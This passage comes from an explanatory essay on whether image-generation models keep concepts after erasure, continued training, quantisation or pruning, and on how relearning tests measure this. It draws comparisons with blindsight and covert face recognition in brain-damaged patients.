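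$$r_t=\frac{\|z_t\|^2-m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}},\qquad m_t=\bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D$$

Here $v_t$ is the variance of the squared length under real noising, so $r_t$ is measured in standard deviations. In the example where the network predicts zero, the final squared length is below 100 instead of about 16,384, and $r_T$ is around −90. Xiang and colleagues saw the same kind of collapse with the untrained denoiser, but the score stayed moderate with Stable Diffusion 1.4. TINA+ therefore penalises paths whose arrays are much too short. Xiang and colleagues report that this suppressed such false reconstructions in their negative-control experiments.

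Xiang and colleagues applied the constrained test to models altered by twelve erasure methods. It still brought concepts back, even where searches for text mostly failed. The researchers conclude that current methods often hide a concept by cutting its connection to words, while leaving the visual knowledge in place.

The control makes this conclusion much more credible because it makes it less likely that the inversion method alone produced the result. It also raises doubt about earlier inversion results without such a control. But the constraint, like the likelihood score in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, depends only on the array's length. Xiang and colleagues present it as a weak test that catches one serious failure, and an array could have the right length and still contain much of the picture.

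They also report that the recovered runs produce concept-specific activity in the denoiser. We would expect this if the model had retained the concept, but when a run ends in a church, a church also emerges in its partly denoised arrays, and the activity may be a response to that church. Similarly, a probe can detect a church in a photograph even if the network has stored nothing about churches.

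### A competent model that never learned the concept

An untrained network has not learned what churches look like, but it also hasn't learned about walls, shadows, perspective or anything else in pictures. Its failure therefore shows only that passing the test requires some visual knowledge in the weights, not necessarily knowledge of churches. A model trained on everything except churches might pass, because a denoiser that works well on buildings in general can probably predict most of the noise in a picture of a church.

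How much this matters depends on how often the test succeeds on models that have the concept ($s$) and on models that lack it ($f$), because a success multiplies the odds of retention by $s/f$. Suppose $s$ is 90%. If the untrained network stands in for models that lack the concept, and the constraint stops nearly all of its false reconstructions, then $f$ is close to zero and a success looks decisive. But if a competent model without the concept succeeded 80% of the time, a success would raise the odds by a factor of only about 1.1, so it would be very weak evidence of retention.

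There is some reason to expect a high $f$ for inversion. People use it to edit their own photographs, which requires the model to reproduce a particular dog or living room that was never in its training data. An unfamiliar *kind* of thing is harder to reproduce than an unfamiliar example of a familiar kind, but the small models trained on coloured circles eventually generated a combination absent from their training data, so some generalisation of this kind is possible.

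However, the shuffled church suggests that even when inversion reproduces unfamiliar pictures, it does so less accurately and from starting noise that is less like real noise. An experimenter could therefore compare how well models reproduce a picture, not just whether they can. If an altered model reproduced churches with smaller errors and from more normal noise than a model trained without churches did, that would be evidence that the altered model had retained something specific.

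Training a large reference model for each concept takes a lot of compute, but a control for individual objects can take less. Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared in August 2022, so it can't have learned the appearance of a landmark whose design became public later. An experimenter could erase the Eiffel Tower from one copy of the model and run the same inversion on photographs of the Eiffel Tower and of several new landmarks. If the model reproduced the new landmarks just as well, its recovery of the Eiffel Tower would show only that it is good at reproducing such structures.

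The same control would work for the other routes, which are a searched text vector, a masked photograph and an outside classifier. Each could target the new landmark, and the landmark's recovery rate would estimate how much that route supplies. The control would not work for churches or tench, because nobody can photograph a suitable kind of church or fish that is new to the model. For those, a small reference model trained without the concept would at least give a measured value of $f$.

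## Forgetting, damage and relearning

Erasure methods mostly target a concept's name, so it isn't surprising that a model can often still produce the concept when the name isn't used. Later training, compression and damage can affect any part of the network, so when they stop a model from rendering a concept, it is harder to guess whether the model still represents it internally.

### How later training overwrites a concept

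Neural networks that learn one task after another tend to lose the earlier ones, often abruptly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Suppose that someone continues training a general image model on portraits alone. Each update moves the weights against $g_p$, the gradient of the loss on portraits, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. An update of size $\eta$ changes the loss on churches by approximately

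$$\Delta L_{\text{church}} \approx -\eta\, g_c\cdot g_p+\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_p^{\top}H_c\, g_p$$

Here $g_c$ is the gradient of the church loss, and the matrix $H_c$ describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. If the model had already learned churches well, $g_c$ is close to zero and the second term dominates. That term is positive near a minimum, so the church loss rises.

Different changes inside a network can raise its loss. A tiny network might turn an input $x$ into hidden activity $h=Ax$ and then into an output $y=Bh$. If later training changes only $B$, the hidden activity stays the same and a new $B$ would repair the damage. If training replaces $A$ with $RA$, where $R$ is an invertible matrix such as a rotation, the information is still in $h$ but in different coordinates, so the old $B$ gives the wrong output. If training changes $A$ so that churches and castles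 produce the same $h$, later layers can't recover the difference.

*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) proposes a measure for classifiers that helps to separate these cases. It fits the best linear probe on the old task before the new training, fits another one afterwards, and takes the difference in accuracy:

$$F=T\bigl(W_a f_a(X),Y\bigr)-T\bigl(W_b f_b(X),Y\bigr)$$

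$X$ and $Y$ are the old task's pictures and labels, $f_a$ and $f_b$ are the network before and after, $W_a$ and $W_b$ are the two probes, and $T$ is accuracy. Suppose a classifier's own accuracy on the old task falls from 90% to 20%, while the probe's falls from 90% to 80%. Accuracy has dropped 70 points at the output but only 10 points when measured from the representation.

As with other probes, the remaining 80% needs a baseline, which here would be a network trained only on the new task.

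*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) tests for the rotated case directly. It trains image classifiers on a sequence of tasks, then fits a linear map from the final model's activity back to the coordinates the model used when it learned the first task. The map restored most of the lost accuracy. It also worked when the probes read the features of a sparse autoencoder, so much of the finer information was still there in roughly its old form. Recovery was incomplete for every training strategy except Learning without Forgetting, which trains a model to keep producing its old outputs while it learns new ones. With the other strategies, some information was probably lost, or at least changed in a way that no linear map could undo.

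A linear translation would also suit image generators, and it could be fitted without supplying the concept. An experimenter would fit it to map a generator's activity after the portrait training to its activity before, using pictures of everything except churches, and then apply it to pictures of churches. If the old church probe worked again, that could not be because the translation had learned about churches from its own examples. The test would still need a control model trained without churches.

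*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) includes a control of that kind, although it studies deliberate unlearning in a classifier. It applies seven unlearning methods to a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes, and compares the results with the original network and one retrained without the unwanted class. A linear probe on the original network identified the class 98.2% of the time. After a method called UNSIR, the classifier's own accuracy on the class was zero, but a probe still identified it 54.2% of the time. This is not clear evidence of hidden knowledge, because the probe may have been choosing the forgotten class too often. It got only 23.9% of the other classes right, and the classifier's own accuracy on them had fallen to 27.6%.

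Good probe results from classifiers might not carry over to generators, because drawing a church takes more detail than recognising one. Training a generator on portraits could destroy that extra detail while barely changing a probe's accuracy.

### Training on generated pictures

A concept can also disappear when each new model trains on pictures that the previous one made. Alemohammad and colleagues reported in 2023 that quality or diversity declines over successive rounds unless each includes enough fresh real pictures. Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that the rarest material disappears first.

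Sampling alone would produce that order. If a model draws a concept in a fraction $p$ of its pictures, the chance that it is missing from a training set of $n$ pictures is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}$$

With 20,000 pictures per round, a concept that appears once in 10,000 pictures has an expected count of 2 and about a 14% chance of being absent from the next training set, after which it cannot return. If each model draws the concept, on average, as often as it appeared in the training pictures, the chance that it has disappeared after ten rounds is about 71%. For a concept that appears once in 100 pictures, the chance is practically zero. Real models probably lose rare concepts faster, because they tend to draw them less often than their training data would suggest, as Bohacek and colleagues found.

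Whether the last model in such a chain retains the concept depends on how each model starts. If every round begins with new random weights, a model whose training pictures included no churches never learned about churches, so it has no representation to recover. If each round continues from the previous weights, the loss is a case of catastrophic forgetting, and a representation might survive. A paper that reports only "collapse" in the pictures does not show which case applies.

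A model can also retain a concept but represent it wrongly. If one model draws Tokyo Tower in the wrong shape and another model trains on those images with the caption "Tokyo Tower", the second model learns the wrong shape and may represent it very clearly. A test for whether the second model has any representation of "Tokyo Tower" would then succeed, even though the representation is wrong.

### Pruning, rounding and lesions

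Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest of a few permitted values. If the values are $\Delta$ apart, the rounding error has a standard deviation of about $\Delta/\sqrt{12}$. A unit that adds up $n$ inputs of typical size $s$ then receives an error of about

$$s\,\Delta\,\sqrt{n/12}$$

If quantisation rounds each weight to one of 16 values between −0.1 and 0.1, the error in a weighted sum of 1,280 inputs of size 1 is about 0.14. That error could hide a concept that shifts the sum by 0.1, but not one that shifts it by 1. If rare concepts produce weaker signals, quantisation should harm them first. But a probe that combines many units could still read a weak signal spread across them, even if later layers, whose weights were fitted to the activity before quantisation, no longer respond to it properly.

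Pruning usually removes a network's smallest weights, and engineers often retrain the network briefly afterwards to restore its quality. With little extra work, they could use this step to test whether an image model that can no longer render churches after pruning still retains information about them. They would leave every church out of the retraining images. If the model could then render churches again, and did so better than a model never trained on churches but pruned and retrained the same way, the surviving weights must have retained information specific to churches.

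In a lesion study, an experimenter disables chosen units and records which concepts the model can no longer draw. Suppose silencing 50 units stops the model from drawing churches but not tench. Those units are necessary for drawing churches, but they may only pass on information from elsewhere in the model. Given the same noisy input, the layers before the lesion behave exactly as they did, so they still represent whatever they did about churches. Finding other units whose loss removes tench but spares churches would at least rule out the possibility that churches are simply easier to disrupt.

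### Savings

Relearning is a way to test for a surviving concept without knowing where to look. Hermann Ebbinghaus used it in the 1880s to measure his own memory for lists of syllables, some of which he could no longer recite but could relearn more quickly than new ones. For a model, savings are the share of the training that it no longer needs:

$$\text{savings}=\frac{N_{\text{new}}-N_{\text{relearn}}}{N_{\text{new}}}$$

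Suppose an altered model needs 40 training steps before a classifier recognises churches in 70% of its pictures, and a comparable model that never had the concept needs 400 steps with the same training pictures and settings. The savings are $(400-40)/400$, or 90%.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding which network is comparable. If an untrained network needs 400,000 steps, the altered model's 40 steps represent savings of 99.99%. But the model trained without churches, which needs 400 steps, would also show savings of 99.9%. The 40 steps are hard to interpret without that second figure. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives this as the main objection to using relearning time on language models, because training a large one from scratch without the removed material is so expensive.

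Deeb and Roger also note that some methods are designed to slow retraining. For a model trained with one of these methods, low savings wouldn't show that the knowledge was gone. ESD could also slow retraining by accident. If undoing its steering took an extra 100 steps, the savings in the example would fall to 65%. Teaching the model to draw churches in response to a new, made-up word might avoid this problem, because erasure never targeted that word.

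### Retraining on the erased concept

*Erased or Dormant?* retrains models in two ways, one of which involves a new word. The paper's first version covers the erasure methods ESD and UCE, and a revision extends the comparison to six methods. In the first version, each altered copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 had one of ten kinds of object erased, and a classifier evaluated its images before and after retraining.

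One of the tests, which the paper calls ESD-Attack, reverses the ESD training. It uses no photographs. For 200 steps, it trains the prediction for "church" towards

$$\epsilon(z_t,t,c^*)+\gamma\left[\epsilon(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon(z_t,t)\right]$$

where $c$ is the prompt for the church, $c^*$ is a broader prompt such as "a photo of a building", and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The other test uses DreamBooth, a standard way to teach a model a new subject. It ties a few photographs of the concept to a rare word over 500 steps, and also trains on pictures of a broader category to limit damage.

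| Concept | Original | ESD | ESD, reversed | ESD, DreamBooth | UCE | UCE, reversed | UCE, DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 77.0% | 4.8% | 74.5% | 40.5% | 25.0% | 76.0% | 78.5% |
| Parachute | 93.0% | 0.0% | 89.8% | 80.0% | 0.9% | 50.8% | 80.0% |
| Tench | 68.0% | 0.0% | 72.0% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 29.5% |
| Golf ball | 93.3% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 33.8% | 68.5% | 90.5% | 15.0% |
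| Average of ten | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

On average, the reversed training completely restored what ESD had removed. How much this shows depends on which network makes the predictions in the formula. If the altered model makes them, the training can only amplify whatever effect the word "church" still has in that model. If the original model makes them, it acts as a teacher, and even a model with no trace of the concept could learn it. The paper's notation leaves this unclear, though one passage refers to signals within the erased models. Using the original model as teacher would explain the near-perfect recovery after ESD, but it makes the tench's failure to return after UCE harder to explain.

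DreamBooth supplies the concept directly by training the model on photographs of it. This training can also make a model worse at drawing the concept. After UCE had been used to try to erase golf balls, the model still drew them in 68.5% of its pictures, but this fell to 15.0% after DreamBooth training on golf balls. A low score after retraining therefore does not show that the concept was missing beforehand. Retraining the original model, before any erasure, in the same way would have shown how high a score the procedure allows.

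The results for painting styles raise a different doubt, because the scores after relearning are too far above those of the original model, which still had the styles, to measure a return to normal. The original model's pictures in Van Gogh's style had a CLIP similarity of 0.189 to the description of the style, and after ESD and then DreamBooth the similarity was 0.492. For Caravaggio, it rose from 0.226 to 0.971.

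Retraining on one graphics card took only about four minutes with DreamBooth and six with the reversed training. But these times are for the cassette player, which the original model drew recognisably in only 6.8% of pictures. The comparison also included no model that had never learned the concepts, so the times don't show whether relearning was any faster than learning for the first time.

### Concepts that return after training on something else

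The obvious objection to such tests is that the retraining teaches the concept again. One reply is to retrain on something else. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased automobiles, ships and birds together from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by seven methods. They then continued training on randomly selected pictures of other objects, as a developer might who simply wanted to improve the model. CLIP judged whether the erased objects appeared when prompted for, and the figures are averages over three runs:

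| Method | After erasure | After training on other objects |
|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| ESD | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SHS | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SalUn | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| SDD | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| MACE | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 2.3% | 3.0% |

SalUn had barely erased the ships, cars and birds to begin with, and SHS's results varied widely from run to run. EraseDiff had suppressed the objects almost completely, yet after training on other things the model drew them nearly every time (99.5%). Some of the new training pictures may have had cars in the background, and the experiment had no control model that had never learned about ships. Still, a model with no knowledge of these objects seems unlikely to reach 99.5% through general practice with others, so this is some of the best evidence that an erased image model can retain a concept.

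Suriyakumar and colleagues found that objects erased with UCE did not return when they trained only small added matrices, and returned only slightly when they trained all the weights. This is much weaker evidence that a model has lost a concept than a return is that it has kept one. Lu and colleagues recovered most concepts from UCE models without retraining, and training on other objects is unlikely to undo UCE's change to a few names.

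With ESD, but not the other six methods, erased objects returned more when more were erased at once. One guess is that erasing many objects weakens the general connection between object names and pictures, and that training on any objects then strengthens it again.

After the further training, models also sometimes drew an erased concept when prompted for something else, such as an automobile instead of an aeroplane. This happened with ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD, each in at least one set-up, and tests using only the erased names would have missed it.

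Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on a much simpler denoiser, which predicts the noise as $Wz_t$ for a matrix $W$. The erased concept occupies a set of directions $C$, and $P_C$ keeps only the part of an array that lies along them. Perfect erasure means $P_CW=0$. They conclude that some return is inevitable whenever the gradients from new training overlap with $C$. Working out the gradient for this model gives

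$$P_C\nabla_W L=-2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,P_C$$

So training does push weights back into the erased directions, and in fact it does so whatever the new pictures show. But that isn't the same as bringing back the concept. If the new pictures have variance $s^2$ along one of those directions, the best weight there is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\bar\alpha_t s^2+1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

When $s^2$ is zero, a denoiser with this weight removes everything along that direction as noise. The weights have changed, but the ships are still missing. After perfect erasure, this simple model could relearn a concept only from pictures that vary in the way the concept did. The quick return in Stable Diffusion therefore suggests that the erasure was imperfect and that other weights still held the information needed to render the concept.

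### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Another reply to the objection is to retrain a model on part of what was removed and test it on the rest. Deeb and Roger did this with language models. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, then randomly divided the facts into a group $T$ for retraining and a group $V$ for testing. Retraining on $T$ might also restore $V$ if unlearning had only suppressed the facts, but it should not help with $V$ if unlearning had removed them.

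This works only if nobody could guess the facts in $V$ from those in $T$. Deeb and Roger define removal in the same spirit. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that can't be guessed, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The information has gone if and only if

$$I\bigl(U(\theta);Y\bigr)=0$$

which means that the weights would have been no different, apart from chance, if the true answer had been the other year.

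They used four sets of questions, including the dates of twentieth-century events and the birth years of people with randomly generated names. Each set had 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. The unlearning used plain sentences and the retraining used multiple-choice questions, so success couldn't depend on one form of words. They also put the original model through the same retraining, and reported

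$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{, unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{, original model after retraining}}$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods when unlearning had done little harm to the model's other knowledge. Because the original model is also retrained, any damage from retraining affects both the numerator and the denominator. A model that only guesses would still have a recovery rate above zero. It would get 25% on questions with four options, so if the original scored 80%, the recovery rate would be 31%.

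Feng and colleagues showed that the requirement of independence can easily fail. They used a language model released before the creation of a popular set of questions about 200 invented authors, so it couldn't have known the answers. After training on 100 to 500 of the questions, it did significantly better on questions it hadn't seen. The correct answers must have had something in common that the model could learn, such as the way they were written. An unlearned model would improve for the same reason, and an experimenter without this control would mistake the improvement for retained knowledge.

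With less retraining, a model has less opportunity to learn the lost material afresh. Feng and colleagues cite a language model whose accuracy on unlearned biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after training on five examples of material it was supposed to keep, compared with 64.4% for the original model. Five examples can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, though they could still teach the model a trick for answering multiple-choice questions.

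An image version would need a group of concepts that one method erases together and whose appearances are independent of each other. Invented emblems would work better than churches or tench, because retraining on castles and town halls would teach a model about towers, and retraining on other carp would teach it most of what it needs for a tench. An experimenter could make up 250 names and give each an emblem with a random shape, background colour, central figure and border, each chosen from five options. After training a model to draw all 250 emblems from their names, the experimenter would erase them all, retrain the model on 200, and prompt it for the remaining 50. A model with no memory of an emblem would get all four features right about once in 625 attempts.

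Two other copies of the model would need the same retraining. One would have learned the emblems and never lost them, so its score would be the best possible. The other would never have learned them, and if it did better than guessing on the 50, the 200 must contain clues to the answers. One weakness of this design, which Deeb and Roger also mention about their invented birthdays, is that a model may store facts from a short burst of extra training differently from what it learned at first, so erasure may affect them differently too. Real landmarks would avoid that problem, and the Eiffel Tower's appearance reveals little about the Taj Mahal's, but a control model that had never seen any of them would be much harder to find.

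## Blindsight and covert recognition in people

Some people with brain damage fail the ordinary test of an ability but pass a less direct one, much as an altered image model can fail to render a concept from its ordinary prompt but pass a recovery test. Neuropsychologists have argued for half a century about what such patients retain. The best-known example is blindsight, in which patients respond to stimuli more accurately than chance in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing.

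### Patient D.B.

The primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, receives most of the signals from the eyes, and each half serves the opposite half of the visual field. A patient known as D.B. lost the right half of this cortex when surgeons removed a non-malignant tumour, and afterwards he reported seeing nothing to his left. Weiskrantz recalls in *Looking back* (2010) that an eye surgeon then noticed D.B. could find an outstretched hand on that side more accurately than expected.

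Weiskrantz had worked on monkeys without a primary visual cortex. One of them, Helen, seemed completely blind a year after her operation. But *Phenomenal consciousness* reports that after a week of patient play she was reaching for a small flashing light, and that seven years later she was avoiding obstacles and picking peanuts off the floor. Monkeys can't say what they see, so experimenters make them choose between alternatives. Weiskrantz, Elizabeth Warrington and their colleagues tested D.B. the same way and published the results in 1974.

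They first asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, and his eye movements matched the lights only weakly. When he reached with a finger instead, the match was very clear, especially for larger targets. He also distinguished an X from an O, and horizontal from vertical lines, well above chance. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* notes that he did better with larger stimuli. An earlier group had tested war veterans with eye movements alone, so they found only the weak effect.

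According to Scientific American, D.B. was astonished by his results because he had thought that his guesses were random. With some stimuli, though, he described "feelings". *Seeing without Seeing?* credits Weiskrantz with suggesting that patients like this ("type 2") differ from those who report no experience at all ("type 1"). To track this difference, Weiskrantz introduced what *A little history goes a long way* calls "commentary keys", which patients pressed after each forced choice to indicate whether they had seen anything.

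The eyes also send signals to other parts of the brain, so losing the primary visual cortex does not cut off all visual input. The largest alternative route leads to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements and can pass signals on to many areas of cortex. Others run through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to visual areas outside the primary visual cortex. Weiskrantz expects different tasks to depend on different routes.

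Early critics proposed more ordinary explanations, such as light scattering into the intact half of the visual field or surviving islands of primary visual cortex. Weiskrantz considers these objections largely answered. But surviving cortex is hard to rule out completely in D.B., because metal clips in his brain prevented anyone from mapping the damage carefully.

### Is blindsight unconscious?

Much of the later evidence comes from another patient, GY, who lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident at age eight. On the side where he reports being blind, he can tell which way something is moving with almost 100% accuracy in some conditions. Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021) that patients like GY do consciously see these stimuli, but so poorly and strangely that they are reluctant to call it seeing.

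The argument depends on a difference between two kinds of test. In a yes-no test, the patient says whether a stimulus appeared, and has to decide how strong a signal deserves a "yes". In a two-interval test, a stimulus always appears in one of two periods, and the patient picks the period with the stronger signal. Caution makes no difference to that choice. If $d'$ is the sensitivity and $c$ is how far the patient's criterion lies above the neutral point, the proportion of stimuli that get a "yes" and the proportion of correct choices between intervals are

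$$H=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2}-c\right),\qquad P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of $x$. Azzopardi and Cowey measured GY's criterion in the 1990s, and found that $c$ was about 2 in yes-no tests and about 0 in two-interval tests. Suppose that $d'$ is 2 in both. GY would then say "yes" to 16% of the stimuli but choose the correct interval 92% of the time. One weak signal and a cautious criterion could therefore make him look nearly blind in one test and quite capable in the other.

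Azzopardi and Cowey found that this was enough to explain GY's results for moving stimuli but not for stationary ones. With stationary stimuli, his sensitivity was higher in the two-interval test even after they allowed for the difference between the tests. Many researchers took this to mean that forced choices can draw on unconscious information that yes-no answers can't.

Phillips prefers an explanation that Azzopardi and Cowey themselves suggested later, which is that GY's criterion for stationary stimuli drifted from trial to trial. If it varies with a standard deviation of $s$, in the same units as $d'$, the sensitivity measured by a yes-no test falls to

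$$d'_{\text{measured}}=\frac{d'}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

With $s=1$, a yes-no test would underestimate GY's sensitivity by 29%, while a two-interval test would still measure it correctly. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that the criterion may have drifted, but ask why it did so only for stationary stimuli. They suggest that GY sometimes experienced the moving stimuli and could use that experience to keep his criterion steady, but had no experience of the stationary ones. Phillips could reply that GY's motion vision was better preserved and more practised, which Michel and Lau call plausible but speculative.

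Their main evidence is a 2011 experiment by Persaud and colleagues. The experimenters used weaker stimuli on GY's good side so that he would perform equally well on both sides. He reported awareness in 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. Phillips objects that equal performance doesn't imply equal experience. A colour-blind person can identify a red traffic light from its position as reliably as other people do from its colour. GY might have had a different kind of experience on his blind side and applied a stricter standard before calling it awareness.

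Michel and Lau answer with another result from the same experiment. GY could bet money on his choices, and he bet just as readily on the blind side, so he wasn't more cautious about those answers. But his high bets matched his correct answers less closely there. He seems to have known that he did well on that side without being able to tell which answers were right, even after years of taking part in such studies.

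The wording of the question also affects what patients report. In a study by Stoerig and Barth, GY's blind area almost disappeared when he had to report whether he was "aware" of a stimulus rather than whether he had "seen" it. This fits Phillips's view, but Michel and Lau point out that a patient may be aware *that* something appeared without being aware of *what* it was. An experience that doesn't distinguish horizontal from vertical lines can't explain how a patient tells them apart. This is their strongest point, but it works only if the experience lacked that detail, and a patient's failure to describe the detail doesn't prove it was missing.

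In a test that seemed not to depend on reports, GY had to choose the part of the visual field where a pattern of stripes had *not* appeared. When the stripes were high-contrast and on his blind side, he wrongly chose their actual location 62% of the time, almost as often as when he was asked to choose it (64%). Persaud and Cowey concluded that the information was unconscious, since otherwise he would have used it to avoid the stripes. But Phillips suggests that GY may have answered as he did in the usual task unless he was confident he saw the stripes. If he acknowledged seeing them in 3% of trials, as in the betting experiment, and was right each time, this strategy would lead him to choose their actual location about 61% of the time. The unconscious account predicts much the same, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

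Michel and Lau also deny that a cautious criterion must be a decision about what to say. Neurons that respond to elephants fire now and then when no elephant is present, yet people don't constantly see faint elephants. There may be a *perceptual* criterion, a level of activity below which a person experiences nothing, and damage could leave GY's signals below it. Researchers can't distinguish this from reluctance to say "yes" using his answers alone. In mice, altering activity in the visual cortex shifted the criterion with little change in sensitivity. The altered trials were unpredictable, so the mice could hardly have changed their strategy deliberately to match them. Such experiments make a perceptual criterion more plausible, but they don't establish that GY's blindness results from one.

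Both sides accept that GY distinguishes more than he acknowledges. They disagree about whether the signals he uses are conscious, but the answer does not affect whether his brain has kept the information.

### Covert recognition of faces

Prosopagnosia, the inability to recognise faces, is a closer match than blindsight to the problem of a lost concept. In blindsight, the information comes in through the eyes during the test, but recognising a face also requires a memory of it. Avidan and Behrmann note in *Implicit familiarity processing in congenital prosopagnosia* that many people who acquire the condition through brain damage still show covert recognition of faces they can't consciously identify.

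In an early case reported in 1984, Bauer showed a man with prosopagnosia photographs of familiar people and read out five possible names for each. The man did no better than guessing when he chose among the names. But his skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating, rose most at the correct name for about 60% of the famous faces, compared with the 20% expected by chance. In a 1987 study, De Haan, Young and Newcombe asked a patient, P.H., to sort printed names by occupation. He was slower when the face beside a name belonged to someone with a different occupation, although he couldn't identify the face. He also learned to pair faces with their true names more easily than with false ones.

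Many researchers concluded that these patients' face recognition was intact but cut off from whatever makes it conscious. The claim that an erased model still has its concept of a church but can't access it is the same kind of conclusion. But *Savings in Relearning Face—Name Associations as Evidence for “Covert Recognition” in Prosopagnosia* points out that faster relearning is also consistent with damage to face recognition itself.

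Measurements of brain activity suggest that prosopagnosia may disrupt face recognition at different stages in different people. In an experiment reported by Dartmouth College, half of the prosopagnosic participants responded differently to famous and unfamiliar faces about 250 milliseconds after seeing a face, but not at 600 milliseconds, when people without the condition do show a difference. The other half showed no difference at either time. Brad Duchaine, one of the researchers, thinks that the first group recognised the faces at an early stage and then lost the information, while in the second group an earlier stage had already failed. The first group's early response doesn't establish that their early stage was working normally.

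### A damaged network with no covert system

Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993), in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, tested whether damage to face recognition could produce the same pattern. They trained a small neural network to link people's faces, names and occupations, then damaged the part that processed faces. The damaged network did badly at naming faces, but it showed covert recognition in three different tasks. For example, it relearned true names faster than false ones, and its response to a name depended on which face accompanied it. These covert effects came from what was left of the damaged part, not from a separate covert system or an intact one that had been disconnected.

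For example, suppose that 100 connections each add 0.01 to the activity of the correct name for a face, and the network gives a name when that name's activity reaches 0.5. Destroying 75 of the connections leaves the activity at 0.25, so the network can't name the face. Training has to add 0.25 for the network to relearn the correct name, but 0.5 for it to learn a new name, which gets no support from that face. The network therefore needs half as much training to relearn the old name as to learn a new one.

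The same weak signal can also pass an easy test and fail a hard one. Suppose that each name a person knows receives some random support, and a face raises the support for its correct name by $d'$ standard deviations. If the person picks the best-supported of $m$ names, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P_m=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\varphi(x-d')\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. With $d'=5$, the person would pick the right name out of 1,000 about 95% of the time. If damage reduced $d'$ to 0.5, they would almost never succeed with 1,000 names (0.5%), but would still be right 64% of the time with two. An experimenter might take these results for a choice system that works and a naming system that doesn't, when both depend on one badly damaged signal.

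Bauer's patient is harder to explain this way, because his answers and his skin conductance concerned the same five names. If both measures drew on the same signal, something must have weakened it further before he gave a deliberate answer. The simulation also doesn't fully account for patients who seem able to sense that a face is familiar. One possible explanation is that a network settles into a stable state faster for familiar faces, but at some levels of damage where the simulated network still showed other covert effects, it settled about as quickly for unfamiliar ones. The simulation shows that covert recognition can occur without an intact hidden system, but it doesn't rule out that some patients have one.

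A more recent patient fits the idea of a weak signal well. *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia using multiple different images* describes Herschel, a 66-year-old man who failed to recognise Paul McCartney or King Charles from any single photograph, but recognised both men when he saw the same photographs together. If each of $n$ photographs gives a weak signal with independent errors, combining them multiplies the sensitivity, $d'$, by $\sqrt n$, so nine photographs would raise it from 0.5 to 1.5. His recognition was inconsistent and did not last, as expected of a signal close to the threshold. But seeing the photographs together might also have given him a cue that restored access to an intact memory.

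If an image model can tell a church from a tench but can't draw a church, or relearns churches unusually quickly, it has probably kept something about them, but the simulation suggests that it need not have kept the whole representation. The same is true of the erased objects that returned after Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a model on other things. In the example with 100 connections, further training that doubled the strength of the surviving connections would bring the name back to its threshold without anyone retraining the name itself.

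A damaged system, unlike one that is only disconnected, should fall short on every sufficiently difficult test. The recovery results for UCE look more like disconnection. For models that lost a concept through ordinary forgetting, partial damage is a serious alternative explanation, and passing a single easy test doesn't rule it out.

### Aphantasia as "imagery blindsight"

About 4% of people have aphantasia, the inability to form voluntary mental images. *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight* (Michel, Morales and colleagues, 2025) proposes that most of them form mental images without being aware of them. *Unconscious mental imagery* (Nanay, 2020) had proposed something similar for at least some people with aphantasia.

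Michel and colleagues rely partly on the finding that people with aphantasia can do well on mental rotation, a task in which they judge whether two shapes would match if one were turned. During imagery tasks, their visual cortex shows activity patterns similar to other people's. *Beyond self-report*, which also draws the comparison with blindsight, adds that there is very little evidence of cognitive deficits in aphantasia.

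Neither kind of evidence establishes hidden imagery. Someone could solve a rotation problem by reasoning about where the parts of a shape lie, and Michel and colleagues accept that some people with aphantasia probably use other strategies. The activity patterns are evidence of information in the visual cortex, but on Harding's account, information counts as a representation only if the brain uses it.

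Some findings suggest that people with aphantasia also lack the usual effects of imagery. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* cites studies in which they reacted less strongly than others to frightening stories, though not to frightening pictures. Reading about hand actions also did not produce the motor-system response it produces in other people. If people with aphantasia had ordinary mental images and lacked only awareness of them, one might expect the stories to frighten them about as much as anyone else. A defender of this proposal could reply that an image must be conscious to frighten someone, but that would make the proposal harder to test.

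People with aphantasia also report fewer details when they recall events. Michel and colleagues suggest that people with aphantasia, like blindsight patients, may be reluctant to report information they don't consciously experience. A forced-choice memory test would help check this. If they chose between "the door was red" and "the door was green" as accurately as other people, reluctance would be a good explanation for their shorter descriptions. If they did worse, some of the detail would probably be missing or too weak to use.

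### What carries over to image models

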